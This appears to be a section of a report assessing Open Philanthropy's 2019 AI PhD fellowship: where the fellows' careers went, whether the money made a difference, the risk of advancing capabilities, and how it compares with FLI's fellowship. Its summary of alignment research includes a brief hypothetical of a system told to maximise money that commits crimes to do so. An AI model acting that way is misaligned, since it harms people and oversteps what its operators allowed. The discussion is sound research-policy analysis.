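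Kalluri was trying to find conceptual reasoning inside machine learning models, or to build it in, which led to work on interpretability and new training objectives. Kalluri hoped this would help shape "a more radical and equitable AI future", and later work had more to do with that hope than with the technical research. In a 2020 essay in *Nature*, Kalluri argued that people should ask how AI shifts power, not just whether it is good or fair.

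In 2025 Kalluri, William Agnew and colleagues published a *Nature* study of computer vision, the branch of AI that deals with images. They traced research papers to the patents that cite them and found that the number of papers linked to surveillance patents rose about fivefold between the 1990s and the 2010s. The trend suggests that surveillance is a common use of the field's research, though a patent does not prove that anyone built or used the technology.

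### Siddharth Karamcheti and Aidan Gomez

Karamcheti studied how to connect language to the physical world, to build agents that "collaborate with humans and act safely in different environments". At Stanford this became research on robots that follow spoken or written instructions. Karamcheti was a lead author on OpenVLA, a 2024 model that takes a camera image and an instruction and produces a robot's movements. The team trained it on about 970,000 recorded demonstrations and released the model for anyone to use. Robots that understand instructions better are easier to direct, but the work mainly increased what robots could do.

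Open Philanthropy said Gomez worked on scaling single networks "towards trillions of parameters, and hundreds of tasks" and took a "humanist stance" on the uses and risks of machine learning. Gomez had already co-written the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind modern language models. Gomez also led FOR.ai, a group that offered mentoring and resources to researchers and linked universities with industry.

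In 2019, Gomez co-founded Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models to businesses, and became its chief executive. FOR.ai later became the basis of the company's non-profit research lab.

Gomez has been openly sceptical of catastrophic AI risk, and told the *Guardian* before the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 that debate about AI wiping out humanity was a distraction from nearer problems such as misinformation. This view differs greatly from Open Philanthropy's, though Gomez does take AI's social risks seriously. Cohere was one of the sixteen companies that signed voluntary safety commitments at the Seoul summit in 2024.

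### Sorting the later work

The table sorts each fellow's later work by the aim that the fellow or their employer states, not by its actual effects. Safety (which includes alignment) and capabilities are defined as earlier in this report. Work counts as adjacent if the fellow or employer describes it as addressing reliability, fairness or social harm more generally.

| Fellow | Research in 2019 | Later work | Category |
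|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Ilyas | Robust and reliable learning | Data attribution, predictable machine learning | Adjacent |
| Julius Adebayo | Robustness, fairness, privacy | Interpretable language models at Guide Labs | Safety |
| Lydia T. Liu | Reliable algorithms with good social effects | Social effects of machine learning | Adjacent |
| Max Simchowitz | Learning in changing environments | Robot learning and control | Capabilities |
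| Smitha Milli | Learning what people want | Social media ranking | Adjacent |
| Pratyusha Kalluri | Interpretability and conceptual reasoning | Power and surveillance in AI research | Adjacent |
| Siddharth Karamcheti | Language-guided agents | Robots that follow instructions | Capabilities |
| Aidan Gomez | Very large networks | Commercial language models at Cohere | Capabilities |

Several of these classifications are debatable. Adebayo is in the safety row because Guide Labs argues that nobody can reliably "debug, align, and trust" a model they don't understand, and the start-up investor Y Combinator's profile of the company, *Guide Labs*, calls its models "easy to align". But Guide Labs sells those models, and a reader who discounts companies' claims about their own products might call the work adjacent.

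Milli's research on ranking would count as safety if one considers a recommendation algorithm that maximizes clicks at its users' expense to be a misaligned AI system. Ilyas's work would count if data attribution becomes a standard way to find out why a model behaves badly. Simchowitz's work on control includes mathematical guarantees about how a system will behave, which some would call adjacent to safety. Depending on these judgments, anywhere from zero to three of the fellows did later work that counts as safety.

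## The case for funding students who choose their own topics

Open Philanthropy never required the fellows to work on AI safety, so it is not in itself a failure that few of them later did. The fellowship was field-building, which is grantmaking that aims to increase the number and quality of people working on a problem rather than pay for a particular project. Whether this was a good use of $2,325,000 depends on an argument of which Open Philanthropy published only part. Catherine Olsson discussed the programme on the Effective Altruism Forum but declined to comment fully on "our entire case" for it, so the staff presumably had reasons they did not make public.

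The argument has roughly five steps. The table shows how explicitly Open Philanthropy stated them in its announcement of the 2019 class and in the version of its main programme page from about autumn 2021.

| Step | 2019 announcement | Later programme page |
|---|---|---|
| AI may change civilisation as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, with serious risks | Stated | Stated, with human extinction named as a possible outcome |
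| Research can improve the outcome | Implied | Stated |
| Able students who are free to choose will find valuable work | Implied | Mostly stated |
| A community that meets regularly will strengthen that work | Partly stated | Partly stated |
| The money changes what the students do | Not stated | Implied |

Almost any grant to reduce AI risk depends on the first two steps. Someone who rejects them will see little point in the fellowship or in the rest of Open Philanthropy's AI grants. The fellowship depends more than most such grants on the students' judgement and on the money making a difference, and Open Philanthropy wrote little to defend either assumption.

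Open Philanthropy gave fellows a "broad mandate" to work out which research was most valuable and to do what they thought would most improve outcomes from AI. A fellow who considered catastrophe unlikely could conclude that it was best to build useful products or study discrimination by algorithms. That would fulfil the mandate without reducing the risks that worried the funder. So the argument works as intended only if fellows share, or come to share, some of those worries.

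The community was one way this might happen. Open Philanthropy wanted a "culture of trust, debate, excitement, and intellectual excellence", and fellows who met once or twice a year could have changed one another's minds about what mattered. But students spend far more time with their supervisors and research groups than the few days a year they would have spent with other fellows. Some fellows already knew each other (Liu and Simchowitz had written a prize-winning paper together), so the gatherings probably mattered most for building contacts between universities.

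### The topics suggested to applicants

Open Philanthropy did give applicants some guidance on what to study. The surviving list is on the later programme page, so the 2019 fellows cannot have read this version before they applied. It centres on AI alignment. To draw it up, Open Philanthropy imagined that developers would build very powerful systems with the methods then in common use. It asked how those methods might produce a system that does not do what its designers intended, and what research would help. Many of the topics fall under reward learning, reliability or interpretability.

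Reward learning means teaching a system what people want when nobody can write the goal down exactly. Open Philanthropy's example was a system told to maximise the money in a bank account, which might commit crimes to do so. The list covers several ways around this, each with a problem of its own:

- A system can imitate people, but if it always does what a person would do, it will never do better than a person.
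- It can infer a person's goal from their behaviour and then pursue that goal more effectively. This is called inverse reinforcement learning. If the system has the wrong model of how people's actions relate to their values, it may behave arbitrarily badly.
- It can learn from people's ratings of its actions. Ratings are expensive, and people may not be able to judge actions much better than the ones they would choose themselves.

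Reliability concerns how systems behave in situations unlike their training data, or on inputs designed to fool them. One suggestion was to train systems to estimate their own uncertainty accurately, so that they could act cautiously when they were likely to be wrong. Another was verification, which means formally specifying a desired property and proving that a system has it. Interpretability was partly a tool for the other two. For example, if people could read the goal a system had learned, they might be able to tell whether it would lead to good behaviour.

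Open Philanthropy acknowledged that the citations in its list over-represented recent papers, work on deep learning and papers by people it had talked to, and that some work on the listed topics would have no bearing on alignment. It also wrote that it "strongly" expected fellows to find relevant lines of work very different from those it cited, so students did not have to choose a listed topic.

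The criteria in the calls for applications became narrower over time, though neither of the last two calls limited students to particular topics. UCSB GradPost advertised the round that closed in October 2020 as "open to students interested in any research topic within AI". For the round that closed a year later, Open Philanthropy wanted "a compelling case" that a student's research would reduce catastrophic risk.

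This narrowed what applicants had to argue, but it is less clear that the fellowship itself became narrower. When Open Philanthropy described in April 2022 why it chose that round's fellows, it listed the same qualities, word for word, as it had for the 2019 class.

### Whether to require safety research

The most obvious objection is that a funder worried about catastrophe should pay for research on preventing it. Some observers assumed that Open Philanthropy was doing so. In December 2019, a reviewer who compares AI safety organisations for donors every year admitted to having mistakenly thought the awards were specific to AI safety. The reviewer presumed that fellows were still likelier than the average machine learning PhD student to work on it, but declined to evaluate the fellowship because of a conflict of interest. In general remarks that were not about this programme, the reviewer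 also said that safety research on current systems is more replaceable than theoretical work on superintelligence, and wanted to see more grants for PhD students who wished to work in the area.

In the forum exchange, the person Olsson had corrected replied that if fellows were not expected to do safety research, "apparently the justification for funding is quite different". That seems right, because a grant to a student already committed to safety mainly pays for research, while the case for funding a talented student without that commitment depends on the chance, which may be small, that they will move into safety research.

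One reason to let students choose their own topics is that nobody knew in 2019 which research would turn out to matter. Open Philanthropy's staff were not specialists in most subfields, and a good PhD student may know more about a narrow topic than anyone at the funder. A fixed list of topics could also go out of date during a five-year award.

But the funder's list included learning from human feedback, which later became a standard part of training chatbots, and interpretability and defences against malicious inputs, which are now large fields. So Open Philanthropy could probably have named a few broad areas without making a serious mistake. These areas may have grown because companies needed them, in which case their growth depended less on the researchers whom philanthropists funded.

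Another reply, in line with Dewey's thinking before the programme began, is that the best time to influence researchers is early. PhD students are still choosing the subject they may work on for decades, and those who become professors will choose topics for their own students. This is a good argument for letting undecided students apply, but a weaker one for supporting them for five years without later checking whether their interest had grown.

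The fellowship may also have made AI safety more respectable. In *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in Transformer (which Coefficient Giving mostly funds), the AI professor David Krueger says that most academics dismissed the field as "very fringe" until quite recently. Naomi Saphra, who studies interpretability, compares their suspicion to how people feel when someone tries to recruit them to a religion. When students with famous supervisors accepted money from a funder that spoke openly about AI risk, the field may have looked less strange to their colleagues.

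Saphra now calls AI safety a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments. It is hard to credit the fellowship with much of this, because the idea of transformative AI became more mainstream over the same period, and ChatGPT must have influenced far more students than 40 fellows did. Fellows who did not work on safety would also have done little to improve the field's reputation unless they talked about safety.

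Fellows may also have had less freedom in practice than the award terms gave them. A fellow could ignore the terms of a supervisor's grant but still needed the supervisor's advice, a recommendation letter and publications that other researchers would respect. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), a paper on the barriers to using research on people in AI safety and ethics, recommends that universities arrange mentoring across disciplines so that students do not depend wholly on one adviser's "agenda and skill set". Open Philanthropy let fellows move to another group or university, which reduces this dependence, but moving is a large step for a student who only wants to try an unusual project.

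### Whether the money changed anything

Additionality is the difference a grant makes compared with what would have happened without it. It is a serious problem for this fellowship because strong PhD students in computer science usually have funding already. Liu, for example, already had a Microsoft fellowship. In its October 2021 call, Open Philanthropy welcomed applicants who had other support if they found the programme's "mission and community" appealing.

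If the award led one of the eight fellows into valuable work that they would not have done otherwise, Open Philanthropy paid about $2.3 million for that change. The cost per fellow falls to about $1.16 million if the award did this for two fellows, and to about $580,000 if it did so for four. These figures leave out smaller benefits, such as a better project or an earlier start, and any effect the fellows had on other people. A funder that thinks AI could end civilisation might consider even $2.3 million cheap, but only if it could not have got the same work without paying.

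Some of the money probably went, in effect, to students Open Philanthropy had not selected. If a professor had planned to pay a student from a research grant and the fellowship covered the cost instead, the professor could use the grant to hire an additional machine learning student, who would work on whatever the grant covered.

The award could change a student's work even if they would have done a PhD anyway, because it freed them from relying on a supervisor's grant. The size of the effect depends on what the fellowship replaced. It could be large for a student who would otherwise have spent five years as a research assistant. Someone like Liu probably already had this freedom and gained more years of it.

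Perhaps the community mattered more than the money, which would explain why Open Philanthropy welcomed students who were already funded. But if so, it could have invited them to the gatherings and paid their travel costs for far less than a stipend and tuition. Without a prestigious award, students might not have come, or might have taken the meetings less seriously.

Selecting for interest in AI's long-term impacts has a further difficulty. Applicants with a stronger interest are more likely to do relevant work, but also more likely to do it without the fellowship. The fellowship probably makes the most difference for students who are curious but undecided, and they are hard to tell apart from applicants who are only being polite about the funder's concerns.

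Open Philanthropy could have learned about the award's effect by following up applicants who narrowly missed out. If they went on to do much the same kinds of work as the fellows, the award probably changed little. The comparison would be rough with eight fellows in a class, but including all five classes would improve it. Open Philanthropy does not seem to have published such a comparison.

### The risk of advancing capabilities

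Some of the 2019 fellows, most obviously Gomez, worked on making AI systems more capable. If faster progress leaves less time to make AI safe, a funder worried about AI risk could do harm by paying for this work.

This objection partly conflicts with the previous one. If Gomez would have worked on very large networks anyway, the fellowship neither sped up that research nor steered Gomez towards safety. The award can only have done harm through capabilities research to the extent that it changed what people did (or freed up money for others, as above). So a critic who thinks the money made no difference should mostly regard it as wasted rather than harmful.

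Limiting the fellowship to alignment would not have removed the risk of advancing AI capabilities. Open Philanthropy noted that better reward learning would let developers apply reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, to a much broader range of tasks. That would improve safety if the systems pursued the right goals, but it would also make them more capable. Even so, not all research is equally useful for safety, and a funder could have favoured projects with clearer safety benefits.

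### Critics of AI safety philanthropy

Little published criticism deals with the fellowship directly. Several works criticise the wider network of donors and researchers it belonged to, and some of what they describe is relevant to student grants.

Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* that a single community, with shared values and ways of producing knowledge, has formed from overlapping groups interested in existential risk, the long-term future and effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. They note that academic research groups have begun to attract sizeable donations for this work. Their main cases are online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions, not PhD fellowships.

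*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) takes from that work a worry about "monoculture", in which a close-knit group relies heavily on trust and reputation and stops questioning its own ideas. It proposes that researchers share their materials publicly so that outsiders can challenge them. Transformer raises a similar point about money, describing a tight circle of donors who fund much of the field and researchers who live, work and socialise together.

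The fellowship is a poor example of insularity, although Open Philanthropy was plainly trying to build a community and described the people fellows would meet as "like-minded". Its fellows stayed at ordinary universities, published at ordinary conferences and disagreed with the funder, in some cases publicly. Paying mainstream researchers to follow their own judgement is a reasonable precaution against insularity. The students most dependent on the community were probably those whose funding required them to share its goals.

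*AI extreme risk mitigation philanthropic sector*, an academic book chapter, makes a different complaint, that donors' efforts in this area are "unusually focused on technical, rather than social issues". It also says that donors get little useful feedback on their strategies, because the harms they fear may only appear in the future. *Studying People to Study AI* says that existing AI safety fellowships train junior researchers effectively but reflect the field's narrow range of methods. The criticism partly applies to Open Philanthropy, which took only students in AI and machine learning. Within that limit, the 2019 class was fairly broad, since Liu and Kalluri were both interested in AI's effects on society.

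### Grants tied to a purpose

Open Philanthropy also tried funding students for a more definite purpose. In 2018 it gave two scholarships to early-career researchers it called "value-aligned and qualified". It did not define "value-aligned", but the phrase presumably means that the recipients shared its aims. Each received roughly $40,000 a year, including tuition and living costs, which was less than a fellow received each year not counting tuition.

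Choosing people for their values reduces the uncertainty about whether they will work on safety, but it leaves open whether the funding changes what they do. Such people may be the most determined to enter the field anyway, though they may also be less able to get other funding. Choosing this way also makes the community less varied.

The Future of Life Institute's *Technical PhD Fellowships* page describes a closer alternative, the Vitalik Buterin PhD Fellowship, which the institute has offered since 2021. It pays tuition and fees for five years, a $40,000 annual stipend in the United States, Britain and Canada, and a $10,000 research fund. The stipend is the same as Open Philanthropy's, but applicants must plan to work on "AI existential safety", which the institute defines as research that analyses how AI could cause an existential catastrophe or that could help to reduce the risk to extremely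 low levels. Students already doing a PhD qualify if they would not otherwise have funding for such research, a condition meant to ensure that the fellowship leads to additional safety work.

Several of the 2019 fellows would have had trouble qualifying under the institute's rules. Work on preventing discrimination by prediction systems, or on making AI systems more competent in general, does not automatically count as existential safety, but it can count if it is part of a coherent plan to reduce existential risk. Interpretability work counts to the extent that it helps show whether a system could behave catastrophically in a new situation. Liu's work on lending and Gomez's on scaling would probably not have qualified, while Milli and Adebayo might have qualified with a suitable plan.

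The institute also tries to influence what fellows do afterwards. A fellow who joins a company such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI within two years of finishing must agree to give half of their gross pay there, including stock options, to charity. The rule also covers safety teams, because the institute considers it harmful on balance to work for a company that is racing to build superhuman AI and not pushing for strong regulation. Open Philanthropy did not even restrict internships. The pledge makes the institute's money less likely to train staff for these companies, but it could also turn away good safety researchers who want to work with the most advanced models.

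A purpose requirement gives professors who need money for students, and students who need money for themselves, a reason to describe ordinary machine learning as existential safety. Open Philanthropy's applicants had a similar incentive when they wrote their research statements, but after winning they no longer had to pretend. The two approaches also overlap, since the funders split the cost of five fellows in 2022.

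The Future of Life Institute is not taking applications in autumn 2026 while it reconsiders its fellowships. Open Philanthropy later put much more money into research on specified topics. *A Call for AI Safety Research*, which closed in April 2025, offered about $40 million over five months for work in a set list of areas, more than four times the estimated cost of all five classes of fellows.

Open Philanthropy invited people who had "barely thought about" these areas to apply, and said that many researchers had switched into safety in the previous few years and done useful work. If established researchers will switch when offered money for a particular project, a funder has less need to support students for years in the hope that they will take up safety. Paying established researchers to switch was a less promising option in 2019, when far fewer academics took the subject seriously.
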